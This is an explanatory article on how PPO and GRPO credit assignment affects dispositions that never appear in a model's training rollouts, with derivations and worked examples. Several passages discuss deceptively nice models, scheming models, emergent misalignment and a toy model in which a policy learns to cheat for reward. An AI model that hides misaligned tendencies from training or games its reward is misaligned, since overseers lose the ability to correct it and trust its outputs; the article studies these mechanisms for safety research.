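# Policy-gradient credit assignment and behaviours that never appear in training

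## What does it mean for a behaviour to go unexpressed in training?

Policy-gradient reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a language model on its own output. The model produces answers, a program or a second model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Credit assignment divides the credit or blame for a score among the things the model did. The two standard algorithms for language models, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), assign scores only to what the model produces during training. A model starts this stage with many habits from earlier training, most of them irrelevant to the tasks it will practise. A habit that never shows up never gets a score, but reward training may still change it.

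### From human text to algebra problems

The earlier training is mostly pretraining, in which the model learns to predict how documents such as books, news articles, code and forum arguments continue. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains why this simple task teaches the model so much. Continuing a worked solution of 347 × 28 requires the method of long multiplication, and continuing a forum argument requires some picture of the people arguing, including their goals, style and temperament. According to the paper, a pretrained model can simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant that users talk to.

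Human writing includes many examples of people shouting to warn a stranger who is about to step in front of a bus. Suppose a model comes out of pretraining with the same inclination. If a user asks about something else but mentions that they are about to mix bleach with an ammonia cleaner, the model warns them. Now suppose its developers train it further, using reinforcement learning on algebra problems in which no one is in danger. What happens to the inclination to warn?

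The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) gives an example of the second stage. The Chinese company DeepSeek started with a base model that it had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) from web pages and e-books. For the mathematical part of the reinforcement learning, it collected 26,000 questions in algebra, calculus, probability and geometry. A program compared the model's final answer with a reference answer and gave a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek left out proofs because they are hard to check automatically. It checked solutions to programming problems with hidden test cases.

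The algebra-only run is a simplification. DeepSeek also trained its R1 model on 66,000 general questions to improve helpfulness and 12,000 more on harmlessness, with separate models scoring the answers, and an inclination to warn people could easily appear there. Algebra is still the right place to start, because if the argument fails there, it is unlikely to hold elsewhere.

### How an output gets its score

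*Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), describes language models in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning. The model is a policy, a rule that gives each possible output a probability in each context. The context starts with a prompt, here an algebra problem, and grows as the model adds one token after another. A complete output is called a trajectory or, more commonly, a rollout. Because the model draws each token at random according to its probabilities, the same prompt can yield many different rollouts, some right and some wrong.

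*ReSyn* (2026), a paper on generating training tasks automatically, describes a loop in which the model samples several solutions to a question and a checker gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its probabilities, to make the correct solutions more likely and the incorrect ones less likely. The lecture slides of Stanford's *Policy Gradients* summarize this as "do more of the good stuff, less of the bad stuff".

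Whether an attempt was good depends on what it is compared with. The slides illustrate this with a simulated humanoid robot that earns reward for moving forwards. In four attempts, it falls on its face, stumbles ahead, walks and runs. All four involve some forward motion and so earn a positive reward, which means a naive update would encourage the robot to fall over some of the time. Subtracting a baseline, such as the average reward, fixes this. The result is called the advantage, and an attempt becomes more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The fall earns less than the average, so the update now discourages it.

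The same arithmetic applies when a model attempts one algebra problem eight times and gets it right six times. The average reward is 0.75, so each correct rollout has an advantage of +0.25 and each wrong one −0.75. GRPO computes its baseline this way, from a group of rollouts on the same prompt, and then divides the differences by the standard deviation of the rewards, which doesn't change their signs. PPO usually gets its baseline from a second network that learns to predict the reward.

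If all eight answers in a group are right, or all eight are wrong, every rollout's reward equals the group average and every advantage is zero. As *Reasoning Arena* (2026) stresses, such a group contributes nothing to the reward-driven update, however much the reasoning differs between rollouts. A behaviour can therefore appear in a rollout without training acting on it. For example, if the model added a friendly warning to one of eight correct solutions, the reward from that group would make the warning neither more nor less likely.

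The last term is on-policy, which describes training on rollouts from the current model. Strictly, this requires fresh rollouts after every update. In practice, GRPO samples from a slightly older copy of the model, and the looser usage covers copies a few updates old. Off-policy training uses text from elsewhere, such as solutions written by people or by a stronger model. According to the survey by Zhao and colleagues, outside text can expose a model to behaviour that it would not reliably produce by itself, whereas on-policy training improves behaviour in the situations the model reaches. DeepSeek's team similarly explains its own success by saying that pretraining on so much mathematics and code had equipped the base model to produce plausible candidate solutions, and reinforcement learning could then find and strengthen the good ones. *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Meterez and colleagues, 2025)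 describes reinforcement learning as amplifying behaviours learned in pretraining. A behaviour that never occurs in the rollouts provides no signal to amplify.

### Behaviour and disposition

A behaviour is something the model does, while a disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way in a certain kind of context, whether or not that context ever arises. A disposition is unexpressed in a training run if it never shows in that run's rollouts. A wine glass is fragile even if it never leaves the cupboard. Similarly, the model in the example is inclined to warn strangers even while it solves for x, though its rollouts contain only algebra. Another model that is indifferent to strangers could produce the same rollouts with the same probabilities, and no checker that reads only those rollouts could tell the two models apart.

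Writers on AI safety usually illustrate this point with a darker example. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* compares a nice model with a deceptively nice one. The two act alike throughout training and differ only in situations that training did not include. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* simulates this on a small scale with a mixture of three "cognitive patterns". The first usually fails the task, the second succeeds both in training and outside it, and the third, misaligned pattern matches the second in training but departs from it elsewhere. Runs from three different starting mixtures produced indistinguishable training curves, but only the run that began with more of the second pattern than the third did well in new situations.

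That simulation uses only a handful of numbers, and Geodesic does not offer it as proof about language models. It also differs from the algebra case. Both successful patterns in the simulation influence the rollouts and receive credit for the results, so training can change their shares. The simple argument assumes that the inclination to warn is not involved in the algebra at all.

A behaviour can also be missing from the rollouts when the model has many opportunities for it. A model that practises programming may be able to cheat on every problem, by writing code that passes the tests without solving the task, and never try it. The algebra problems offer no opportunity for the behaviour, but in both cases the training algorithm has no instance of it to score.

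### The argument in three steps

The case for survival is short:

1. The algorithm scores only outputs that the model has sampled.
2. It adjusts only outputs that it has scored.
3. Therefore it leaves alone any behaviour that the model never samples.

In the example, if the model attempts each of 26,000 problems sixteen times, the run produces 416,000 rollouts, all of them algebra. None contains a warning, so training has no warning to make more or less likely. After training, the model should warn someone who mentions the bleach and the ammonia as readily as it did before.

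*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, comes close to this argument when it explains why current models do not get all the reward they could in training. It suggests that many of them probably finish reinforcement learning without having tried various kinds of cheating that would have been rewarded. Because the models never explored those behaviours, training never reinforced them, and the models stayed closer to how they were after pretraining. The essay offers this explanation in passing, qualifies it with "likely", and gives no measurements to support it.

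The three steps apply to bad behaviours as well as good ones. The argument is the same if we replace warnings with an inclination to flatter people who are about to make a ruinous investment, or to help a stranger into danger, so anyone who finds it reassuring about good habits must accept it for bad ones too.

Both halves matter to people who train models. Geodesic Research's mission is to produce starting points for reinforcement learning from which good tendencies persist through the rest of training. It also fears that reinforcement learning for capability on long-horizon tasks, which take a model many steps to complete, may be the most critical source of bad tendencies. Some evidence suggests that early tendencies last. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied how much text about well-behaved AI the pretraining data contained, and the effects remained visible after post-training. Models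 trained on more of the positive material behaved better than models with post-training alone. However, that post-training consisted of supervised examples and learning from preferences between pairs of answers, without the checker-scored practice that the three-step argument describes. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* notes that the earlier work had not tested whether such effects last through the reasoning training that leading models now undergo.

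### Where the argument could break

The three steps assume that the model never samples the behaviour, which is a strong assumption when outputs are drawn at random, hundreds of thousands of times, from a policy that gives at least a little probability to almost anything. Some algebra problems also describe dangerous situations, such as two trains approaching each other on a single track or a ladder sliding down a wall with a painter on it. A model with a strong inclination to warn might add a sentence about the painter, and the probability of that sentence would then rise if the answer it came with scored above average and fall if it did not.

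A behaviour should count as unexpressed only if it is absent from the whole training run. *The behavioral selection model* describes a model that tries a particular cheat early in training, is penalised a few times, and never tries it again. Someone who looked only at the later rollouts would find no trace of the cheat and might conclude that training had never affected it, even though training had suppressed it.

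The other weak point is the inference from "not directly adjusted" to "unchanged". A direct update is a change in an output's probability that happens because that output was sampled and scored, and an indirect update is a change with any other cause. If the warning never appears, the three steps rule out a direct update to it but not an indirect one. An obvious possible cause is that the same parameters produce both the algebra and the warnings, so a step that improves the algebra may also change the probability of a warning.

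Experiments have shown that narrow training can change a model's behaviour in unrelated areas. Marks and colleagues review the best-known result, emergent misalignment, in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code in reply to simple programming requests. The model then began to express a wish to harm humans or take over the world, although the training examples dealt with neither. In another experiment, training a model to use archaic names for birds led it to state that the United States has 38 states. Both experiments used examples that the researchers supplied, so they do not establish what happens when a model is trained on its own scored rollouts. Researchers at OpenAI have used reinforcement learning to study whether rewarding beneficial traits in one field, such as health, improves behaviour in unrelated ones.

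Disuse might also weaken a behaviour. *The behavioral selection model* offers this as a conjecture about scheming models, which pursue reward in training only as a means to some other end. If such a model never has occasion to do anything else, its other propensities may atrophy, since a network without the unused circuitry would be simpler. The same reasoning would apply to an inclination to warn strangers that goes unused through 416,000 pages of algebra. The direct test would be to train a model on one task while repeatedly checking a trait that shows only on another. Geodesic lists this experiment among the work it would like others to take on.

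## Which outputs does a PPO or GRPO step change directly?

The claim that reward training adjusts only the outputs it has scored is based on one formula, the policy-gradient estimator. Its short derivation shows where sampling comes in.

### From expected reward to sampled tokens

Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for a complete output, $r(x,y)$ for its reward, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ produces $y$. The aim of training is to increase the expected reward:

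$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

The sum covers every output the model could possibly produce. The gradient of $J$ is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises $J$ fastest. Since the rewards don't depend on the parameters, only the probabilities need differentiating:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Nobody can compute this sum for a language model. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{50}$ different outputs that are only ten tokens long. The way round the problem is the log-derivative identity. The derivative of $\log \pi$ is the derivative of $\pi$ divided by $\pi$, so $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, and therefore

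$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Each term now includes the probability of its output as a factor, so the sum is an average over outputs drawn from the model. An algorithm can estimate this average by sampling outputs.

Two refinements lead to the form that people use. One is the baseline. The probabilities always add up to one, so $\sum_y \pi \nabla \log \pi = \nabla \sum_y \pi = 0$, and subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the exact gradient as it was. Stanford's lecture slides recommend doing so because it can make the estimate less noisy. The other is to split outputs into tokens. The probability of an output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum. For $N$ sampled outputs, the estimate is

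$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_t \hat A_{i,t}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

where $\hat A_{i,t}$ is the estimated advantage of token $t$ in output $i$, and $y_{i,<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, start from this estimator, which they describe as the most commonly used one.

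Every term in the gradient estimate $\hat g$ belongs to a token that the model sampled, so an output that the model didn't sample gets no direct update. But the exact gradient has a term for every possible output, weighted by its probability.

The formula also applies outside reinforcement learning. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, uses one expression of this kind for several training methods. If people write the outputs and every advantage is 1, the formula describes ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The argument that unexpressed habits survive therefore depends on where the outputs come from.

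### PPO's clipped objective

Strictly, the estimator calls for fresh samples after every step. Those are expensive, so engineers would like to take several steps on the same batch. Schulman and colleagues found that doing this with the plain estimator often leads to destructively large changes. PPO is their remedy. It tracks how far each sampled token's probability has moved since sampling, using the ratio

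$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

and it maximises the average, over sampled tokens, of

$$\min\left(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat A_t\right)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the clip function replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2. Raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage improves the objective until the token is 1.2 times as likely as it was at sampling. Beyond that, the objective is flat and the token stops contributing to the gradient. A token with a negative advantage stops contributing once its ratio falls below 0.8. Because the objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, a token still contributes when its ratio has moved the wrong way, for instance when a token with a positive advantage has become less likely.

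Schulman and colleagues tested the effect of clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at $\epsilon = 0.2$, compared with −0.39, worse than random, without clipping or any other restraint.

At the first step after sampling, every ratio equals 1 and the gradient of $\rho_t$ equals the gradient of $\log \pi$, so PPO's first step is the same as the plain estimator's. On later steps, clipping can remove the gradient term for a sampled token. It can't add a term for an output that the model never sampled, and it doesn't limit how much that output's probability changes, because PPO computes no ratio for it.

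PPO's baseline usually comes from a second network, called a value function. Its prediction of the final reward changes as the text grows, so tokens in the same output can have different advantages. Suppose the network predicts 0.75 while the model is solving a problem correctly. The model then copies a minus sign wrongly, and the prediction drops to 0.10 and stays there. The final answer is wrong, so the reward is 0. The tokens' advantages depend on a setting called $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$ and no discounting of later rewards, a token's advantage is the final reward minus the prediction just before that token, so every token up to and including the error gets −0.75 and every later token gets −0.10. With $\lambda = 0$, the advantage is the change in the prediction from one token to the next, with the final reward replacing the prediction after the last token. The error gets −0.65, the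 last token gets −0.10, and every other token gets zero.

A good value function with a low $\lambda$ could therefore keep a sentence that had nothing to do with the answer from being credited or blamed for it. *DeepSeekMath* explains that this is difficult with language models because a reward model usually scores only the last token, which makes it hard to train a value function that is accurate at every earlier token. The value function is also typically a separate network about as large as the model being trained.

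### GRPO's group comparison

GRPO does without the value function. In a group of $G$ outputs, every token of output $i$ gets the advantage

$$\hat A_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

GRPO puts these advantages into PPO's clipped objective, which it averages over the tokens of each output and then over the group. It also adds a penalty for moving away from a reference model. In the group of eight rollouts with six right answers, the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1.73.

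In the original GRPO experiment, DeepSeek's researchers sampled 64 outputs for each question and updated the policy once before sampling again. Because there was only one update per round, every probability ratio was 1 when the gradient was computed, and clipping had no effect. The reward-driven part of each step was therefore the plain policy-gradient estimator with a group average as its baseline.

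Groups whose rewards are all the same drop out of the update, and they are common. If a model solves a problem with probability $\mu$, a group of $N$ rollouts contains both right and wrong answers with probability $1 - \mu^N - (1-\mu)^N$ (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026, *F-GRPO*). With groups of eight, 43% have no effect if the model solves the problem 90% of the time, and 92% have no effect if it solves the problem 99% of the time. *DAPO* (2025) discards prompts that produce such groups and keeps sampling until every group in the batch has both right and wrong answers.

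A group whose answers all receive the same reward provides no learning signal in GRPO and its close relatives, but it can in PPO. If all eight answers are right but the value network predicted 0.75, each answer still has a positive advantage at the start, and PPO reinforces whatever the eight outputs contain.

### Every token shares the score

A checker that grades only the final answer gives one score for the whole response. GRPO then assigns the same advantage to every token, whether it belongs to the decisive algebraic step, a variable name or a stray remark. Suppose the model correctly answers the problem about the painter on the sliding ladder and adds that someone should hold the ladder. In the group with six right answers, each token of that remark gets +0.58. If the same remark had come with a wrong answer, each token would have got −1.73, even though the remark had nothing to do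 with the mistake.

The Stanford slides illustrate the problem using the example of a robot learning to fold a jacket. In one attempt the robot never touches the jacket, in another it folds only the sleeves, in a third it only flattens the jacket, and in the last it folds the jacket. The first three attempts all earn zero, which is below average, so training discourages folding the sleeves as much as doing nothing.

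*Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) describes the penalties on irrelevant tokens as noise that can damage a model's command of language without correcting its reasoning. Over many rollouts, opposing updates may cancel, depending on how these tokens correlate with the reward.

An equal advantage doesn't mean an equal change. Li (2025), in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, works out the change from the model's final calculation. For each candidate token the model computes a number called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total:

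$$P_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

If the model samples candidate $c$ with advantage $A$, a step of size $\eta$ calls for these changes:

$$\Delta z_c = \eta\,(1 - P_c)\,A \qquad\qquad \Delta z_j = -\eta\, P_j\, A \quad \text{for every other } j$$

A token that the model was 99% sure to write therefore barely moves, while an unlikely one moves by almost the full amount. In the remark about the ladder, most of the push falls on the first word, where the model could easily have continued the algebra instead. The remaining words are fairly predictable once the sentence has begun and change much less, so the direct update mainly affects whether the model begins such a remark.

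*DeepSeekMath* also tried finer scoring, in which a reward model scores each step of the reasoning. This outperformed scoring only the final result. Tokens still share credit, though less broadly, because each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones. An early remark about the painter would still share the credit for everything that followed.

### Contexts that training never visits

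Li's formulas also include a change for every candidate that the model did not sample. The effect on unexpressed behaviour is easier to see if we ignore shared parameters and treat the policy as a table. Each row is a context, each column is a possible output, and each cell holds its own separate logit.

If training never visits a context, nothing in that context's row changes. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) gives the mathematical reason for a softmax policy of this kind. The probabilities in one row don't depend on the logits in another, and the gradient for a row is proportional to how often the policy visits that context, so a context with no visits has no gradient. This holds for any number of steps and any rewards. The row for a user who is about to mix bleach with ammonia is therefore identical before and after the 416,000 pages of algebra.

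### Outputs that go unsampled in a visited context

In this example, the context does come up in training and has four possible outputs, A, B, C and D. Each is a single choice, so one row of the table is enough. The model samples a group of four and gets A, A, B and C. A is right and B and C are wrong, so the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. D, the least likely output, isn't in the group.

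With a step size of 0.1 per sample, each sample of A changes D's logit by $-0.1 \times 0.01 \times 1 = -0.001$, and the samples of B and C each change it by +0.001. These changes cancel exactly because GRPO's advantages sum to zero within a group. For A, B and C, the same cancellation leaves only the terms that come from being sampled.

| Output | Probability before | Advantages of its samples | Change in logit | Probability after |
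|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5000 | +1, +1 | +0.2 | 0.574 |
| B | 0.3000 | −1 | −0.1 | 0.255 |
| C | 0.1900 | −1 | −0.1 | 0.162 |
| D | 0.0100 | none | 0 | 0.0094 |

The update leaves D's logit unchanged, but D loses 6% of its probability because the softmax divides by the sum of all the exponentiated logits. That sum is now 1.064 times its former value, mostly because A's logit has grown. This indirect update doesn't require shared parameters, so it occurs even in a table where every output has its own cell.

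D would lose the same 6% of its probability whether it were a better answer than A, a rude remark, or a warning to the painter. Any other output missing from the group would also lose 6%, so the unsampled outputs keep their proportions to one another. D has become more likely relative to B and C, which each lost about 15%.

D's probability can also rise. If B and C had been right and the two A's wrong, the logits of A, B, C and D would have changed by −0.2, +0.1, +0.1 and 0, and D's probability would have risen to 0.0104. Roughly, unsampled outputs lose probability when training reinforces what the model already tends to do and gain probability when training discourages it.

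Penalising a mistake does not always raise the probability of every other output. If the update uses only the sample of C, with its advantage of −1, C's logit falls by 0.081, and those of A, B and D rise by 0.05, 0.03 and 0.001. A takes most of the probability that C loses, rising to 0.515, while D's probability falls to 0.0098 even though its logit rises. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) discusses this squeeze effect. Penalising a token that isn't the most likely one moves probability disproportionately towards the most likely token, while penalising the most likely token flattens the distribution.

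PPO's clipping doesn't prevent D's decline. After a second step on the same four samples, A's probability is 1.29 times its original value, and B's and C's are 0.71 times theirs. All three ratios are now outside the permitted range, so the gradient is zero and the update stops, but D's probability has already fallen to 0.0087. The second step also moves D's logit very slightly, because the ratios now weight the advantages and the weighted sum is no longer zero. In PPO with a learned baseline, the advantages need not add up to zero even at the first step. With a baseline of 0.25 instead of the group mean, and no rescaling, the same samples would lower D's logit by 0.001 at the first step, though A's growth would still account for nearly all of D's loss.

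### Would more samples protect D?

With a large enough group, D would be sampled and get a direct update. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) proves that the average change to an output's logit, over everything the policy might sample, is proportional to the output's probability times its advantage. Suppose D is also correct and the algorithm could follow the exact gradient without sampling. The expected reward is then 0.51, and A and D both have an advantage of 0.49. Per unit of step size, A's logit rises by 0.245 and D's by 0.0049. A's logit rises so much faster that D's probability still falls, even though D is correct and the gradient includes it.

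More samples improve the combined probability of all correct outputs. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) splits the change in this total into a part from sampled outputs, which is never negative, and a part from unsampled outputs, which can be positive or negative. The unsampled part shrinks as the group grows. In the paper's simulation, very large groups raised the probability of every correct output as well as the total. However, almost all the correct outputs there started out equally likely, so none had to compete, as D does, with a correct answer fifty times as likely.

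Plyusov and colleagues simulated a policy with 128,000 possible outputs, 10,000 of them correct, to see how the gains are distributed. They measured the share of the initial probability on correct outputs that belonged to outputs whose own probability had not fallen. The total probability of correct outputs rose at every group size. At intermediate sizes it rose quickly, but the retained share collapsed because a few sampled answers gained probability at the expense of the rest. Small groups preserved more because in many of them the outputs were all correct or all incorrect, so they had no effect. Very large groups preserved more because they left little of the correct probability unsampled.

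The update in both papers differs slightly from the one in the worked example. Their update weights each sampled output by its probability, so D's logit would also move. Outputs compete for probability in the same way under either version.

Measurements on real models are consistent with this. Peng and colleagues tracked the most likely candidates for each token while training a 3-billion-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Under GRPO, the top candidate's probability rose steadily while the probabilities of plausible alternatives fell. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested feedback on correct and wrong answers separately. A 7-billion-parameter model trained only on its correct answers did better on a single attempt, but with more than eight attempts per problem it solved fewer problems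 than the untrained model. Training only on wrong answers kept the variety of outputs close to the original. Peng and colleagues found that such training slowed the concentration of probability on the top candidate but didn't prevent it. Neither experiment can isolate the effect of the softmax denominator, because shared parameters also affect the outputs of a real network.

### Sampled outputs with no advantage

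An output can also appear in the rollouts and score exactly at the baseline. With GRPO and right-or-wrong rewards, this happens only when every output in the group gets the same reward, and then nothing in the row changes. With graded rewards, it can happen even when the rewards differ. Suppose the model samples A, D and C, which earn 1, 0.5 and 0. Their advantages are +1.22, 0 and −1.22. D's logit doesn't change, but its probability drops to 0.0096 because A's logit has risen. An output that the model never sampled would be affected in the same way.

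### How far the strict guarantee reaches

The guarantee that training leaves a behaviour exactly as it was therefore holds only in contexts that training never visits. In a visited context, an unsampled behaviour gets no direct update but still competes for probability with everything that was rewarded. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026), which used GRPO to train a table of 512 prompts with 16 possible outputs each, notes that a trait cannot rise or fall if no output in the table displays it. That condition doesn't cover D, which is in the table with a probability of 1% but wasn't drawn.

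A language model's context includes the text written so far, so the guarantee also covers the rest of a behaviour that never starts during training. Suppose the model could begin a warning in the middle of the ladder problem but never does during training. The ladder problem is a visited context, so the probability of the warning's first word can fall there. The context that consists of the ladder problem plus that first word is never visited. In a table, its row would be unchanged, so if the model did begin the warning after training, it would finish it just as before.

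If a language model were a table with a separate row for every possible text, this would be nearly enough to support the argument for survival in the algebra example. The inclination to warn might fade a little in problems about ladders and trains, but it would remain unchanged for the user with the bleach. Nobody could store a language model that way, however. Li writes the change in the parameters as the product of two factors: the change in the logits derived from the samples, and a matrix that describes how the logits depend on the parameters. That matrix keeps the rows of a table separate, but in a neural network the same parameters help to compute the logits in every context, including those that training never visited.

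## When is a disposition orthogonal to reward?

Two gradients determine how a training step on algebra changes the probability of a warning about bleach. Write $D(\theta)$ for the expected level of a disposition in the contexts where it would show. For the inclination to warn, $D$ is the probability of a warning, averaged over prompts like the one about bleach and ammonia. $J(\theta)$ is still the expected reward on the training prompts. A small step of size $\eta$ along the gradient of $J$ changes $D$ by approximately

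$$\Delta D \approx \eta\, \nabla_\theta D \cdot \nabla_\theta J$$

The dot is the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds up the results. It is positive if the parameter changes that raise reward also tend to strengthen the disposition, and negative if they tend to weaken it. If it is zero, the two gradients are at right angles and the disposition is reward-orthogonal. A step that improves the algebra then leaves the disposition unchanged, apart from effects that shrink with the square of the step size.

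### Absent, uncorrelated or orthogonal

Two other conditions are easy to mistake for orthogonality, because in both of them the reward seems to have no bearing on the disposition.

| Condition | What must hold | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpressed | No rollout in the run shows the disposition | None of the 416,000 pages of algebra contains a warning |
| Reward-uncorrelated | Some rollouts show it, and its covariance with the advantage is zero | Remarks about the painter's safety are as common in right answers as in wrong ones |
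| Reward-orthogonal | $\nabla D \cdot \nabla J = 0$ | A step that improves the algebra does not change the probability of a warning about bleach |
| Reward-conflicting | $\nabla D \cdot \nabla J < 0$ | Long safety remarks use up the space for the answer, so the model learns to leave them out |

Anyone with the rollouts can search them to check whether a disposition is unexpressed, or count to check whether it is uncorrelated with reward. Orthogonality depends on the model's parameters, so a disposition can be orthogonal to reward in one model but not in another, even if their rollouts are identical.

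In a tabular policy, the gradient of $J$ is zero in the rows of unvisited contexts, so a disposition that shows only there is always reward-orthogonal. This is not guaranteed for a neural network. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference with a small language model. The researchers first used supervised fine-tuning to teach the model two characters. "Alice" answers multiple-choice questions marked A and refuses questions marked B, while "Bob" does the reverse. The questions are otherwise identical, and the model replied as each character about half the time. The researchers then ran reinforcement learning on A questions only, rewarding correct answers. After this training, the model almost always replied as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions.

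Answering B questions was unexpressed throughout that reinforcement learning, because no B question came up. It was also strongly reward-conflicting. Answering them did not itself reduce reward, but it was Bob's behaviour, and Bob refused the questions that earned reward when answered. The researchers created this link deliberately, so the result shows that a behaviour can be completely suppressed without appearing in the rollouts, but not how often ordinary training produces such links.

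### Why zero covariance is not enough

Reward-uncorrelated dispositions can change even in a table, where no parameters are shared. Suppose one context has four possible outputs, two of which show some trait:

| Output | Shows the trait | Probability before | Reward | Advantage | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.400 | 1 | +0.20 | +0.08 | 0.425 |
| 2 | no | 0.400 | 0.75 | −0.05 | −0.02 | 0.384 |
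| 3 | yes | 0.100 | 0 | −0.80 | −0.08 | 0.091 |
| 4 | no | 0.100 | 1 | +0.20 | +0.02 | 0.100 |

The expected reward is 0.8 both for outputs with the trait and for outputs without it, so the covariance between trait and reward is exactly zero. The last two columns show one step of size 1 along the exact gradient, which changes each logit by the output's probability times its advantage. This step raises the probability of the trait from 0.500 to 0.515.

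To see why, write $p_i$ for the probability of output $i$, $A_i$ for its advantage, $s_i$ for its trait score (1 or 0) and $\bar s$ for the average trait score. Then

$$\text{Cov}(s, A) = \sum_i p_i\, A_i\, (s_i - \bar s) \qquad\qquad \nabla D \cdot \nabla J = \sum_i p_i^2\, A_i\, (s_i - \bar s)$$

The covariance is 0.04 + 0.01 − 0.04 − 0.01 = 0, but the inner product is 0.016 + 0.004 − 0.004 − 0.001 = 0.015. Probability counts twice in the inner product because a likely output receives more updates and the same change in its logit moves more probability. The trait's successful example, output 1, is common. Its failure, output 3, is severe but rare, so the model seldom samples it and has little probability to take away from it.

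The extra factor can reverse the sign. In the previous section's example, the rare output D lost probability under the exact gradient even when it was correct. In that case, its covariance with reward is +0.0049, but the inner product is −0.0005.

Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, compare the softmax policy gradient with the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory, in which a strategy's share of the population grows in proportion to its advantage over the average. The softmax policy gradient has an extra factor of the action's own probability. They were concerned that this factor makes learning slow to revive a neglected action. In one example, an opponent in matching pennies plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. By the switch, the learner has almost stopped playing tails, so its logit for tails recovers slowly.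 They propose a one-line change to the algorithm that removes the factor by skipping the gradient through the softmax.

The natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the output probabilities, also removes this effect. *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (2022) reports that the systematic part of learning with a sampled natural gradient is replicator dynamics, to leading order in the learning rate. Under these dynamics, each logit changes in proportion to the advantage alone and the trait changes in proportion to the covariance, so a small step in the four-output example leaves the trait at 0.500. Whether a disposition is orthogonal to a reward therefore depends on the update rule as well as on the disposition and the reward. The optimisers used for language models usually rescale each parameter separately, so they follow neither the plain gradient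 nor the natural gradient exactly.

### The conditions can change during training

Even under the natural gradient, the four-output trait rises from 50% to 80%, although it starts uncorrelated with reward. Outputs 2 and 3 get less reward than outputs 1 and 4, so they gradually disappear. Outputs 1 and 4 get equal reward, so the natural gradient preserves their four-to-one ratio. Once output 3 begins to fade, the remaining examples of the trait have above-average reward, and the trait's covariance with reward becomes positive.

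Under the ordinary softmax gradient, the trait ends higher still, above 80%. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that if several options share the highest reward and some other option earns less, the ratio of a likelier top option's probability to a less likely one's strictly increases throughout training. Output 1 therefore becomes even more likely relative to output 4.

The sign of the inner product can also change during training. In one case of Geodesic's toy model, an honest attempt earns 0.8 on average, because the model can solve only 80% of the problems, while cheating always earns 1. Suppose the model starts with 30% honest attempts, 3% cheating and 67% plain failure, which gives an expected reward of 0.27. Cheating has the larger advantage, 0.73 against 0.53, but honest attempts are ten times as common, so their logit rises about seven times as fast and cheating becomes rarer relative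 to honest attempts. Once failures have almost vanished and the expected reward passes 0.8, honest attempts score below average and the policy shifts towards cheating. In Geodesic's simulations of the exact gradient, a policy with a low initial rate of cheating learned the honest solution first, but enough further training always led to cheating.

### The Price equation

In 1970, George Price published an exact equation for how natural selection changes the average value of a trait from one generation to the next. Soubki and colleagues derive the same equation for language models, treating prompt-output pairs as the population and a training step as one generation.

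Let $P_t(x,y)$ be the probability of a prompt and output at step $t$, and let $s_t(x,y)$ measure how strongly that pair shows the trait. The trait level $T_t$ is the average of $s_t$ under $P_t$. Define the weight

$$\omega_t(x,y) = \frac{P_{t+1}(x,y)}{P_t(x,y)}$$

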